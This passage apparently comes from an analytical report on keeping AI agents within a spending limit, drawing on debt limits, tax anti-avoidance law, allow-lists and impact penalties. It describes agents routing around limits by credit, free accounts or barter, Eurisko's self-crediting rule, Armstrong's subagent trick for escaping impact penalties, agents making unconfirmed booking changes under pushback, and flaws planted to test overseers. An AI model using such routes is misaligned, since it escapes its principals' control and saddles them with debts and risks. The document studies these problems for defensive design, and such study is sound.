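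If an agent can alter its own safeguards, its designers need an alternative to route-by-route patching from the start. Lenat met a simple version of this problem in his program Eurisko, where one rule of thumb rose almost to the maximum score for usefulness by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising conjecture. He found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

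## What debt limits and tax rules show about patching

Governments set financial limits long before companies gave budgets to AI agents, and public accounts record how people responded. On Arbital, Yudkowsky cites people who obey only the letter of a law as evidence that his argument applies in practice, though he warns that they are poor analogies for mathematical algorithms. Debt limits and interest ceilings show what people do when a limit covers only some ways of reaching a result. Tax law also has limits defined by purpose, which forbid a result however people reach it.

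### Borrowing through public authorities

Most US states restrict their guaranteed debt, which the state promises to repay from taxes if necessary. These restrictions don't cover borrowing by public authorities, such as the agencies that run toll roads. Public authorities have their own budgets, borrow without the state's guarantee, and repay lenders from tolls, rents or fees.

Krol (1997), in *A Survey of the Impact of Budget Rules on State Taxation, Spending*, reports that two 1991 studies, by Beverly Bunch and Jürgen von Hagen, found that states that limit guaranteed debt issue relatively more nonguaranteed debt. According to Krol, von Hagen also scored the strictness of each state's budget rules and found a higher ratio of nonguaranteed to guaranteed debt where the rules were strict. In *A Note on the Empirical Effectiveness of Formal Fiscal Restraints*, von Hagen used nonparametric tests,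 which compare groups without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. The restraints changed how likely states were to make particular fiscal choices but did not prevent extreme outcomes.

The effect of limits on total debt is less clear. Krol reports that von Hagen found no significant difference in debt per person between states with and without limits, although the median was lower in states with them. Von Hagen's later review, *Political Economy of Fiscal Institutions* (2005), concluded that states under strict limits swap one kind of debt for another and leave the total unchanged. Poterba and Rueben cite several of the same studies for the view that restricted states borrow less overall and rely more on off-budget debt. In both readings, states shift to other kinds of debt, but the readings differ on whether limits also reduce total borrowing.

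Nationally, nonguaranteed state debt grew by 16% a year from 1981 to 1985, while guaranteed debt grew by 4%, according to GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. Bahl and Duncombe report in *State and Local Debt Burdens in the 1980s* that the nonguaranteed share of state debt rose from 50% in 1970 to 71% in 1989. But federal aid and federal tax policy also changed in the 1980s, so debt limits can't explain the whole shift.

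New York is an extreme case. In the magazine article *Cranking the Debt Machine*, Rubenstein reports that the state officially owed $29 billion in 1991 and that its public authorities owed another $28 billion not included in that figure. The Volcker Alliance (2022) still described New York's heavy use of authorities that issue their own bonds as relatively uncommon among the states.

Sometimes the people subject to a limit created the way around it themselves. Pennsylvania capped municipal borrowing at a percentage of taxable property value, but in 1935 its legislature exempted corporations owned by local governments. Towns then set up such corporations to build schools and airports. This is like letting the company's agent write exceptions to its own $100 limit.

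Kiewiet and Szakaly (1996) question whether evasion explains these figures. In *Constitutional Limitations on Borrowing*, they found that states did not generally seem to issue nonguaranteed debt to get around their limits. A state may use a toll authority because it wants drivers to pay for a bridge, and might have done so without a limit. Likewise, an agent that uses a free hosting plan might have chosen it under any budget, so the principal cannot easily tell whether the agent was avoiding the limit. Kiewiet and Szakaly also found that the form of the limit matters. States that banned guaranteed debt or required a referendum had less guaranteed debt than states that required only a large majority in the legislature. But according to von Hagen's review, they also found that local governments tended to borrow more where the state could borrow less.

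Comparing states at a single moment can also mislead, because states that already spend heavily may be more likely to adopt limits. Krol describes a study by Kim Rueben of limits on taxes and spending that addressed this problem. In a simple comparison, the limits were associated with higher spending. But some states let citizens propose laws directly, which makes a limit more likely but, Rueben argued, doesn't itself affect current spending. Using this difference between states, she estimated that the limits reduced combined state and local spending by 1.8%. The state-level cut was larger, but local governments partly made up for it.

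Some budget rules seem to work. In Krol's account, Henning Bohn and Robert Inman studied 47 states from 1970 to 1991, adding up the general budget and five other funds so that a state could not hide a deficit by moving it between them. States that had to eliminate any deficit by the end of the year had general budget balances about $100 per person higher. States that only had to plan a balanced budget at the start of the year showed no such effect. Rules also worked better when the judges enforcing them were elected by the public rather than chosen by the governor or legislature. Krol advises voters to extend their limits to nonguaranteed debt and off-budget spending. For the company, that would mean counting invoices and free accounts as well as card payments.

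A firm limit can also lead the spender to put pressure on whoever set it. Von Hagen's review cites a study of Italian local governments that overran their budgets in the 1970s and 1980s, then threatened to close hospitals and schools unless the national government paid, which it usually did. An agent that spends its whole $100 on two thirds of a database leaves its principal with a similar but milder choice between paying more and going without the rest, even if the agent intends no threat.

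### Debt outside the reported deficit

European governments provide a better test, because a common rule took effect at a known time and their accounts record both the deficit and the debt. Members of the monetary union agreed to keep annual deficits below 3% of GDP and debt below 60%. The Stability and Growth Pact made the deficit limit binding from 1998, and exceeding it did a government more political damage than exceeding the debt limit.

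von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, studied what they call stock-flow adjustments in the 15 countries that then belonged to the EU. If B is a government's debt at the end of year t and D is its deficit during that year, the adjustment is

SFAₜ = Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁ − Dₜ

If a government's debt grows by €40 billion while it reports a deficit of €25 billion, the €15 billion difference is the adjustment. Some adjustments have innocent causes, such as exchange rates or the timing of payments, and these should roughly cancel out over the years, but others persist. Suppose a government borrows €1 billion and gives it to a state railway. If it records the payment as a subsidy, the deficit rises by €1 billion. If it records the payment as an investment in shares, the deficit doesn't change, but debt still rises by €1 billion and the railway can spend the money on things the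 government would otherwise have paid for.

Von Hagen and Wolff model a government that wants its debt to rise by Δ* but faces a limit on its deficit. Missing its target costs it α and hiding debt costs it γ, because the public may find out. When the limit binds, the government hides

S = α(Δ* − D)/(α + γ)

and when it doesn't, the government hides nothing. If the government wants to borrow 5% of GDP, reports a 3% deficit, and the two costs are equal, it hides 1% and gives up the other 1%. If a recession triples the cost of missing the target, it hides 1.5%. This is close to the earlier account of the agent's shadow price, with the risk of exposure as the cost of the detour.

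The data cover 1980 to 2003. Before 1998, deficits and adjustments were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. From 1998, the correlation was −0.53, so governments with larger adjustments tended to report smaller deficits. In the main regression, each additional percentage point of adjustment under the pact was associated with a deficit 0.25 points lower. Adjustments offset most of the change in the part of the deficit caused by the business cycle.

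The effect was concentrated where the limit was binding. Von Hagen and Wolff separated governments whose debt they expected to rise by more than 3% of GDP from the rest, and excluded years with a budget surplus. For these governments, each additional point of adjustment went with a further fall of 0.62 points in the reported deficit after 1998. For the others, the estimate was 0.11 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

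The estimate of 0.62 is imprecise. Its standard error of 0.29 gives a 95% range from about 0.05 to 1.19, and only six years of data fall under the pact. Large adjustments are also not always evasion. Finland's debt in 2003 was 64 percentage points of GDP higher than its past deficits implied, largely because it had used budget surpluses to buy assets instead of repaying debt. The main result held when von Hagen and Wolff dropped Finland and several other countries in turn.

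The limit may still have restrained borrowing. In a simpler version of the regression, with adjustments at zero, debt grew by about 4.5% of GDP a year before the pact and by almost three points less afterwards. Other things changed in those years too, but the result is consistent with the limit reducing borrowing and moving some of it elsewhere. Poterba (1996), in *Do Budget Rules Work?*, had similarly concluded that budget rules in general matter, but that the evidence was too coarse to predict the effect of a small change in wording.

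### Toasters and the regulatory dialectic

In 1933 the US Congress banned interest on ordinary current accounts and had the Federal Reserve cap the rates banks paid on savings, under a rule known as Regulation Q. When market interest rates rose above the caps in later decades, banks competed for deposits with toasters, crockery, free services and more branches. These in-kind transfers did not show up in the interest rates banks paid.

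Regulators patched this route by capping the cost of gifts. Under a later version of the Federal Reserve's rules, a gift counted as advertising instead of interest if it cost the bank no more than $10 for a deposit under $5,000, or $20 for a deposit of $5,000 or more. A bank could give at most two gifts per account in a year. On a deposit of $5,000, a $20 gift is worth 0.4%. But a customer who could split the money among ten accounts of $500 might collect ten gifts of $10, worth 2%. Limiting gifts per account has the same weakness as counting an agent's free workers by alias.

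Other ways around the interest-rate ceilings remained. From 1972, some savings banks offered interest-bearing accounts with a withdrawal slip that worked much like a cheque. Money market funds bought short-term government and company debt and paid savers close to the market rate. The ceilings did not apply to these funds because they weren't banks. In 1980 Congress voted to phase out the ceilings on savings, and the last ones ended in 1986. Patching stopped because the limit was removed, much as raising the agent's cap to $140 would leave it no reason to evade the cap.

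The economist Edward Kane called this pattern the regulatory dialectic, after Hegel's sequence of thesis, antithesis and synthesis. A regulator imposes a rule, firms find a way around it, the regulator writes a new rule, and the cycle repeats. Firms usually adapt faster, since a bank can launch a new account in weeks while a rule may take years. Kane developed the idea in papers on banking from 1977 onwards. In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (1981), he argued that inflation had made avoidance more profitable (in the terms used for the agent, it had raised the shadow price of the ceiling) and that new technology had made avoidance cheaper.

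### Limits by purpose in tax law

Tax authorities have often had to patch one loophole after another. In the 1980s and 1990s, some UK employers paid bonuses in gold bars to avoid national insurance, a charge on earnings that then applied mainly to cash. When the government closed that loophole, employers switched to other assets, including fine wine and diamonds. In December 2004 a Treasury minister, Dawn Primarolo, announced that future laws against such schemes could apply from that day, and Parliament later backdated some of them accordingly. A backdated patch removes the profit from being first to find a loophole, but the government still has to find the loophole itself.

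The United States had taken a different approach since *Gregory v. Helvering*, a 1935 Supreme Court case. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held shares in another firm. If her company had handed her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, in September 1928, she set up a new company, had the shares transferred to it under a rule that exempted corporate reorganisations, and dissolved it six days after creating it. She then sold the shares for $133,333 and reported a capital gain of about $76,000.

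Every step matched the statute's definition of a reorganisation. The Court accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, but asked whether what Gregory had done, apart from the tax motive, was what the statute intended. Without needing a rule against six-day companies, it decided that the new company had no business purpose and existed only to pass the shares to her, so she owed the tax on a dividend.

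Later courts developed this reasoning into the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if, apart from its federal income tax effects, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it. A taxpayer who cites potential profit to meet these conditions must show that the expected pre-tax profit is substantial compared with the expected tax benefit.

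Suppose a company has a $10 million gain and would owe $2.1 million on it at the 21% federal rate. An adviser sells it a set of financial contracts that a technical rule treats as producing a $10 million loss. The contracts almost cancel out, earning only $50,000, and the adviser charges $200,000. The company is certain to lose $150,000 before tax, so the contracts don't meaningfully improve its position, and its only reason to buy them is tax. The scheme therefore fails both parts of the test, whatever the technical rule provides.

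If the adviser charged only $20,000, the company would make $30,000 before tax, or 1.4% of the tax benefit, which is still hard to call substantial. If the profit were $400,000, or 19%, a lawyer couldn't be sure whether it was substantial, because the statute doesn't give a percentage.

Congress also set a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts, and good faith is no defence. The table applies both rates to the scheme with the $200,000 fee, ignoring interest and legal costs.

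| Penalty | Result if the scheme works | Result if the authority defeats it | Chance of defeat at which the scheme stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$1.95 million | −$0.15 million | 93% |
| 20% | +$1.95 million | −$0.57 million | 77% |
| 40% | +$1.95 million | −$0.99 million | 66% |

With no penalty, a company whose scheme failed would lose only the cost of the scheme, so the scheme would be worth trying unless the authority defeated at least 93% of such schemes.

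The UK's general anti-abuse rule of 2013 covers arrangements that have a tax advantage as one of their main purposes. It cancels the advantage if the arrangements "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. Even if a judge finds the arrangements unreasonable, the rule does not cancel the advantage if a reasonable person could disagree. The judge considers whether the result fits the principles and policy behind the tax law, whether the arrangements involve contrived or abnormal steps, and whether they aim to exploit a shortcoming in the law.

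The tax authority must prove its case, and it must first ask a panel of outside experts for an opinion. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel found that a company had not taken a reasonable course of action when it rewarded people with gold bullion under an elaborate set of obligations. This was essentially an old avoidance method, but the rule would have applied equally to an asset nobody had thought of using before.

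### What purpose rules achieve and what they cost

It is hard to measure how much avoidance these rules have prevented, because a scheme that nobody sells leaves no record. Before Congress acted in 2010, its Joint Committee on Taxation forecast that the new provision would raise about $4.5 billion over ten years, while corporate income tax raised about $190 billion in 2010 alone. Courts had already applied the doctrine for decades, so the forecast covered only the effect of writing it into statute and adding penalties, and is weak evidence of the value of the doctrine itself. The UK introduced its 2013 rule between two other measures, a 2004 duty to disclose avoidance schemes and a 2014 power to collect disputed tax in advance, so a fall in avoidance could have come from any of the three.

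Limits defined by purpose also need patches, though apparently less often. Australia adopted a general anti-avoidance rule in 1981 and amended it in 2013, after companies had persuaded courts that their schemes had saved no tax, because they would otherwise not have made the taxable deal. Canada adopted a similar rule in 1988 and added an economic substance test and a penalty in 2024. Legislators in both countries revised the test for avoidance instead of adding to a list of banned methods.

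One argument for precise rules is that vague ones burden people who intend to comply. A company considering an unusual but honest deal may have to pay for legal opinions or abandon it, and nobody records the abandoned deals. Vague rules also give officials power to treat similar taxpayers differently. Governments have tried to limit these problems, but this has brought back some of the detail that a general rule was meant to replace. The UK tax authority publishes long guidance with worked examples, and for about a decade US tax examiners needed a senior official's approval to impose the economic substance penalty.

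Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of rules, which settle in advance what the law permits, and standards, which leave much of that to whoever judges the case. Rules cost more to write but less to apply, so they make sense for common behaviour, while standards make sense for behaviour that is rare or varied. If a precise rule costs $150 to write and judging a case under a general standard costs $15, the rule pays for itself after ten cases. A precise rule would therefore be justified for monthly billing if an agent uses it every week, but not for a route the agent might use once.

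David Weisbach pointed out in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that taxpayers can choose which cases become common. Suppose a rule gives the right result for 99 transactions in 100. The error in the hundredth would hardly matter if nobody could choose that transaction. But once advisers notice it, they sell it to their clients, and the legislature needs another rule for a transaction that used to be rare. With a general standard in reserve, the legislature can keep its rules fairly simple because it does not have to anticipate every exception. This supports using precise rules for ordinary business and a purpose-based limit for anything designed to get around them.

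### From taxpayers to AI agents

The European evidence matches the company's problem most closely. A government that wants to borrow 5% of GDP under a 3% limit has much the same reason to look for a way around the limit as an agent that could use $140 but has $100.

Unlike a legislature, a company can change an agent's instructions in minutes without winning a vote, inspect every purchase, and test a rule in simulation before using it. But an agent can act much faster than a bank or a tax adviser, and could try several suppliers before anyone at the company reads the first alert.

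Courts are even slower. The Supreme Court decided Gregory's case more than six years after she sold her shares. That delay is tolerable for tax because the government can collect the money later with interest, but it would not be tolerable where an agent could do irreversible harm.

Penalties also transfer poorly to agents. The 40% penalty deters companies because they want to keep their money. An agent has no money of its own, so a fine would fall on its principal. Its developers can train it to avoid unauthorised purchases, and its principal can shut it down, but neither works the way a fine does on someone who weighs it against a possible gain.

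The UK's test also relies on judges, advisers and taxpayers roughly agreeing on what is reasonable. Gregory could presumably see why a company that lasted six days looked suspicious, even if she thought the law allowed it. A language model could probably explain what was wrong with her scheme, but tax cases can't show whether it would apply the same judgment to its own purchases.

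## Allowing only listed sources, or penalising total gains

An allow-list permits listed sources of resources and refuses all others. Unlike a purpose-based limit, it does not require anyone to judge what a transaction was for, and unlike a patch, it does not require anyone to have thought of the route. Yudkowsky recommends it as the general remedy for the nearest unblocked strategy. The agent cannot use any unlisted lender, even one that opened yesterday, so the company only has to watch for changes at the sources it has listed.

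### Setting up the list

For the database job, the company might list two data sellers and a hosting company. Each entry should specify the product and the terms, such as price data from the first seller, paid in advance. If an entry gave only the seller's name, the agent could also use anything else the seller offers, which may include paying by invoice, free trials or a marketplace where other firms sell.

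The company then puts $100 into a prepaid balance that has no overdraft and accepts no deposits from anyone else. The agent has no card, no wallet of its own and no authority to accept a supplier's terms. To buy something, it sends a request to a purchasing program, which checks it against the list and the balance before placing the order. A request to buy on credit fails because no entry on the list allows credit. The agent can't earn money either, because it has nowhere to receive it.

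A prepaid balance doesn't limit free resources or stop a credential from working after a refund, so the company also has to count what the agent acquires. Zhu and Wang divide an acquisition into six steps. The agent proposes it, and the system reserves the money or permission it will use up, sends the order, quarantines what comes back, works out what the agent could do with it, and only then activates it. A $20 server would stay in quarantine until a program had read its actual permissions from the provider's records, and it would stay locked if those records were missing or ambiguous. After activation, the agent gets a handle that works only through the company's own software, which checks each use. The agent never holds the server's password.

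Zhu and Wang's reference rules accepted all 20 legitimate sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a smaller trial with Docker, a tool for running programs in isolated containers, both legitimate cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised request to start a container. Zhu and Wang chose these cases themselves, so the results mainly show that the software follows its rules. Getting the necessary information from providers may be harder, since no single unit of the 32 they audited, drawn from five sources, contained everything the activation step requires.

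### Sharing one budget among several agents

Delegation needs its own rule, because giving a second agent a separate budget would raise the total limit. The simplest solution is to take the second agent's budget out of the first agent's. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that does this. A Concordat budget can limit tokens, dollars and tool calls (the requests a model makes to other software). If an agent with $100 hands $30 to a second agent, it keeps $70. The second agent can pass on part of its $30 in the same way, so the allowances never add up to more than $100, however many agents share the work. The library also prevents an agent from receiving an unlimited amount of anything that is limited for the agent that delegated to it.

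An early version, 0.0.3, accepted negative amounts in this subtraction, so an agent with $100 could hand over −$50 and be left with 100 − (−50) = $150. The programs that ran the agents also kept going after the dollar budget had run out. Sikaroudi fixed both faults in version 0.0.4, which accepts only finite amounts of zero or more. He doesn't report that any agent exploited them. There is a good chance that no more patches of this kind will be needed, because subtraction can go wrong in far fewer ways than a market can. The company can test the subtraction by trying to hand over negative, zero and very large amounts and checking that the total never rises.

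Concordat counts tokens and tool calls itself, but it doesn't include model prices, so it still relies on the application that uses it to deduct the dollars spent. If the company's purchasing program failed to report a $20 server, the agent would appear to have $20 more than it did.

Sikaroudi's experiment tested a different part of the library, the one that withholds tools from a model until it is allowed to use them. He ran 50 simulated airline tasks in which the agent needed a customer's explicit "yes" before changing a booking, and he told the simulated customers to push back the first time it asked. An ordinary agent with the rule in its prompt made unconfirmed changes in 13 of the 50 tasks with gpt-4.1, and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. The Concordat agent made none, but that result was guaranteed because the same test for "yes" both unlocked the tools and counted the violations.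 The ordinary agent's results are more informative. With Haiku, it had broken no rules when the customers were cooperative, which suggests that a rule in a prompt can look reliable until the agent meets resistance.

The restriction may have made the agent slightly less useful. With Haiku, the Concordat agent passed 105 of the 128 runs and the ordinary agent passed 112, a difference that could be due to chance. In 11 of the 13 runs that only the ordinary agent passed, the Concordat agent gave up and transferred the customer to a human. An agent that can buy only from listed suppliers will similarly need to know what to do when the purchasing program blocks an order. Concordat lets developers define steps that a model can request but only a person can approve, and the company could handle requests for new suppliers this way.

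### Routes that bypass the check

The guarantee holds only if every acquisition passes through the check. Zhu and Wang make this the first assumption of their proofs, but it is hard to satisfy when an agent has general-purpose tools. The agent building the database needs a browser to read competitors' prices. It could use the same browser to open a free hosting account or answer an advertisement for paid work, without sending a request to the purchasing program. An agent with an email account could ask a stranger for a gift, and one that can read the company's files might find a colleague's password.

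The company can close these gaps by controlling the tools as well as the money. It could send all web traffic through a program that loads pages but blocks sign-up forms, and let the agent write only to addresses the company has approved. More simply, a separate program could collect the web pages and give the agent copies, so that the agent has no internet connection. The purchasing program would then be the agent's only way to obtain anything else.

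But the agent's goal hasn't changed, so it still has the same reason to look for a gap in the check. The company should therefore repeat its simulation with the allow-list in place, and count both failed and successful attempts to get around the list.

### What the list refuses

An allow-list also blocks sources the company would have approved. Suppose a trade association gives anyone who registers free price data that the agent is about to buy elsewhere for $25. Registering creates an external account, so the purchasing program refuses the request, and the agent spends $25 of its $100 on the same figures. The company may never find out unless it records refusals.

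Letting a person review requests recovers some of this loss. If the agent makes 20 requests a month and each takes 15 minutes of an employee's time at $40 an hour, the reviews cost $200 a month. They pay for themselves if at least eight of the requests would each save $25. With fewer, it would be cheaper to refuse all 20. This calculation leaves out the value of a better database, which might justify more reviews.

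If the company saves time by approving whole categories, it can end up forbidding routes within them one at a time. Suppose it allows any free service from a trade association. The agent finds an association that gives new members $50 of hosting credit, which also qualifies. The company excludes hosting credit, and on the next job the agent joins an association that lends its members computers. The company could have avoided this by approving only the first association's price data. Narrow entries with an expiry date keep the list from growing into a general permission, but someone has to keep renewing them.

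People can also weaken a list by extending the software around it. The Concordat library partly guards against this. When a developer adapts an existing agent, it checks whether the new version can reach one of the original's states without going through the required steps. Sikaroudi's example is a refund agent that must verify the customer's identity, propose a refund and get a person's approval. The library rejects a version with an added "instant refund" tool that goes straight to the refunded state. But it compares only the names of states, so it would accept a tool that paid the customer and left the agent in the "verified" state.

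### Penalising gains in ability

A second method penalises the agent for becoming able to do more, however it does so, and therefore needs no list of sources. It comes from attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) developed in *Conservative Agency* for agents in small simulated worlds. They wanted to prevent an agent with a badly specified goal from doing lasting damage before its designers could correct the goal. Since the designers don't yet know the correct goal, their method penalises the agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of other goals.

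Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in situation s and from then on pursued goal i as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent's reward R(s, a) for its actual task becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Here Scale(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ sets how much the penalty matters.

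Suppose the agent has its full $100 and the other goals are running a website, sorting photographs and translating documents. If it does nothing now, it could score 10, 20 and 10 on these goals, and these scores are proportional to its money and computing power. It can accept $30 worth of computing power either as a gift or on credit, in which case the company will pay the invoice. It can also accept $30 worth of price data on the same credit terms. All three offers end today.

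| Action | Website | Photographs | Translation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Accept computing power on credit | 13 | 26 | 13 | 12 |
| Accept computing power as a gift | 13 | 26 | 13 | 12 |
| Buy computing power from the $100 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Buy price data from the $100 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 12 |
| Accept price data on credit | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The gift and the credit receive the same penalty, although no rule mentions either. The scale is 40, so with λ = 1 each penalty is 12/40, or 0.3. If the extra computing power would add 0.24 to the agent's reward for the database, the agent would lose 0.06 by accepting it, so it declines. With λ = 0.5 the penalty is 0.15, so the agent gains 0.09 and accepts. The penalties are equal only because the company pays the invoice. If the agent had to repay the credit from its own budget, the credit would add less to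 its future abilities and the penalty for accepting it would be smaller.

The last two rows are less encouraging. The company asked for price data to be bought, but buying it uses up $30 that could have served the other goals, so it is penalised as heavily as the gift. Accepting price data on credit, which caused the original problem, carries no penalty because competitors' prices don't help with sorting photographs.

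The company could do better by penalising only increases and adding the database to the set of goals. The agent would then be penalised for buying data on credit but not for the approved purchase. But finding a cheaper supplier also increases the agent's ability to finish the database, so the agent would have a reason not to look for one.

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five small grid worlds, each with a different way to go wrong, such as pushing a crate into a corner or disabling an off-switch. An ordinary learning agent got three of the five wrong. The full version of their method, which planned ahead with a perfect model of the world, got the best result in all five. It used randomly generated goals, and five goals were enough to make a difference. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later used a single random goal in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid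 of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. Their agent completed its task while avoiding many side effects. Neither experiment involved money or a market.

### Gains that escape the penalty

The offers in the table ended the same day because accepting credit that remained available would hardly change what the agent was able to do. An agent that did nothing today could still accept it tomorrow. Turner and colleagues met this problem with the off-switch. The agent could disable the switch immediately to avoid being shut down, or wait one step and disable it then. Comparing these two options gives a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would have given 250, at the rate at which they discounted future rewards. They solved the problem by comparing the two situations after several steps of doing nothing, by which time an agent that hadn't disabled the switch would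 have been off. That doesn't help with credit that any customer can have at any time, since it will still be available after the wait.

An agent can also reduce the penalty by gaining resources in small steps. Suppose an agent with $100 receives a single gift of $100. Its penalty, divided by the scale, is 100/100, or 1. If it instead receives four gifts of $25, the scale grows after each one, and the penalties are 25/100, 25/125, 25/150 and 25/175, which add up to about 0.76. Turner and colleagues allow other scales, such as the penalty for some mild action, and a fixed scale would remove this advantage.

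Choosing λ is difficult too. In the example, λ must be above 0.8 to deter the gift, since 0.24/0.3 = 0.8. But if buying the price data adds 0.2 to the agent's reward, any λ above about 0.67 deters that too, so no value of λ deters the gift but allows the purchase. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the useful range may be very small, so lowering λ in steps could turn an agent that does nothing straight into an unsafe one.

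The penalty also depends on what the agent's actions are compared with. If they are compared with a world in which the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its work once it has collected the reward. In one of the grid worlds, agents that used this comparison rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back on the belt. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive, but Lindner and colleagues show that it also removes the incentive to prevent delayed effects of earlier actions. In their example, an agent leaves the house to go shopping, and the wind from the open door may knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Similarly, an agent already penalised for opening a trial account would have no reason to cancel it before it became a subscription.

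Doing nothing isn't always safe either. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a motorway. Inaction is less risky for the company, because an agent that stops buying data usually does no harm beyond leaving the database unfinished.

They also object that such penalties measure the size of a change and not whether it is bad. A chemical plant that minimises the weight of its waste might choose a process that produces light but toxic waste. The company would much rather have a $30 gift than a $30 debt, but the penalty is the same for both.

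### Gains held by a second agent

The formula measures only what the first agent could do. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, showed how to exploit this in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. In his grid world, a robot's goal is to reach a blue button, and the penalty depends on how easily it could reach a red one. The robot builds a second robot and programs it to do nothing for two turns and then act without restriction. During those two turns, the first robot could still walk to the red button, so its own ability hasn't changed and it incurs no penalty. From then on, the first robot does nothing, which by definition incurs no penalty, while the second robot acts.

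The trick works best if the first robot gives up control of the second, because being able to order it to the red button would count as the first robot's own ability. In the company's case, the agent might set up a second agent that takes no orders from it but has the goal of finishing the same database. The second agent could then borrow without limit.

If the penalty counts only losses of ability, compared with a world in which the agent never acted, Armstrong finds that it still stops the first robot from weakening itself. But a spending limit is meant to prevent gains, and Armstrong thinks an agent could still satisfy a penalty on both gains and losses in unhelpful ways. For example, if the penalty measured how much cash Armstrong was carrying, he could spend or drop the cash and keep a bank card.

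More generally, Armstrong argues that an agent can lower its measured ability by restricting its own future choices, even without a second agent. For example, the company's agent could rent a large server locked so that it can only process competitors' prices. The server wouldn't help with websites, photographs or translation, so it would carry no penalty.

One proposed fix was to add a goal whose value would change whenever the agent created a second agent. Armstrong, in *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, replied that this would require a general definition of a second agent, which nobody has and he suspects is impossible. The penalty for creating one would also have to exceed all the penalties the agent would avoid afterwards. A company has an easier task than Armstrong's designer because it can bar its agent from starting or paying other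 agents, but then it is relying on an allow-list again.

### Use with language-model agents

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that measures of this kind are limited to fairly simple environments, because they require the situation to be observable and advanced agents work in settings that nobody can observe completely. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes a version of these measures based on the agent's beliefs as one of five parts of a formal design for agents that accept correction.

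Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a penalty of the same form to language-model agents. Instead of measuring the agent's abilities, they use scores from a group of overseers, which can be weaker models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a safe default. This avoids calculating what the agent could achieve on other goals, which would be hopeless for an agent on the open internet.

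The test used 300 real software problems. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten overseers running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each solution after seeing it alongside four randomly chosen files from the project.

| Selection method | Selected solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
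|---|---|---|
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Penalty, target of 25% flawed | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Penalty, target of 5% flawed | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the safe default | 0.0% | 12.0% |

The system also adjusts λ automatically. With a target of 5%, each flawed solution that gets through raises λ by 0.285 and each clean one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 clean solutions cancel out one flawed one. This avoids having to guess λ in advance, but at the 5% target the agent solved about half as many problems as it did without the penalty, and only slightly more than the safe default.

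The experiment didn't test whether an agent gains resources, and its penalty measures the overseers' concern rather than any ability. A company could still adapt it to purchases, with stopping and reporting back as the safe default, but the company would have to learn fairly quickly which purchases had been breaches. Overman and Bayati prove an upper bound on the average rate of bad outcomes and show that if reports arrive up to D decisions late, the bound after n decisions rises by D/n. If an invoice reveals a breach 100 decisions later, the bound after 1,000 decisions is 10 percentage points higher. They also caution that controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to very rare disasters, such as a single ruinous loan.

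The penalty can also prevent a purchase only if at least one overseer scores it differently from stopping. If they all gave an order with a thirty-day invoice the same score as stopping, the order's penalty would be zero and no value of λ would prevent it.

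## Writing the limit by its purpose

The company could also tell the agent what the $100 limit is for. A limit written this way forbids the agent from obtaining more than its allotted resources by any route. The company then doesn't have to predict the next route, as it does with patches, or approve every source beforehand, as it does with an allow-list. But someone has to judge whether each deal breaks the limit, and that will usually be the agent.

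The company set the limit because it didn't want debts in its name, dealings with strangers or an agent with more reach than it had agreed to. The agent is trying to finish the database, and it can defeat the company's purpose by accident. If it fails to cancel a free trial before the trial becomes a subscription, for example, the company owes the money whether or not the agent meant to spend it. The limit should therefore depend on what the agent obtained. The agent's reasons help the company predict what the agent will do next.

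### One limit in two wordings

After four patches, the company's instructions might read: "Spend no more than $100. Do not buy on credit, take paid work, borrow or start free trials." A version that states the purpose might read: "Use no more than $100 worth of outside resources on this job, no matter who pays for them or when. We don't want debts we haven't approved, dealings with people we haven't chosen, or access we don't know about. If $100 isn't enough, stop and tell us what's missing."

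Suppose the agent has spent its $100 when a data seller offers it another $30 worth of price data in exchange for a copy of the company's own sales figures. Neither wording mentions barter. An agent that follows the list of bans can accept, while an agent that follows the purpose has to refuse, because accepting would bring the resources it has used to $130.

| Offer | List of bans | First sentence of the purpose version | What the company would want |
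|---|---|---|---|
| $30 of data in exchange for sales figures | Allowed | Forbidden | Refuse |
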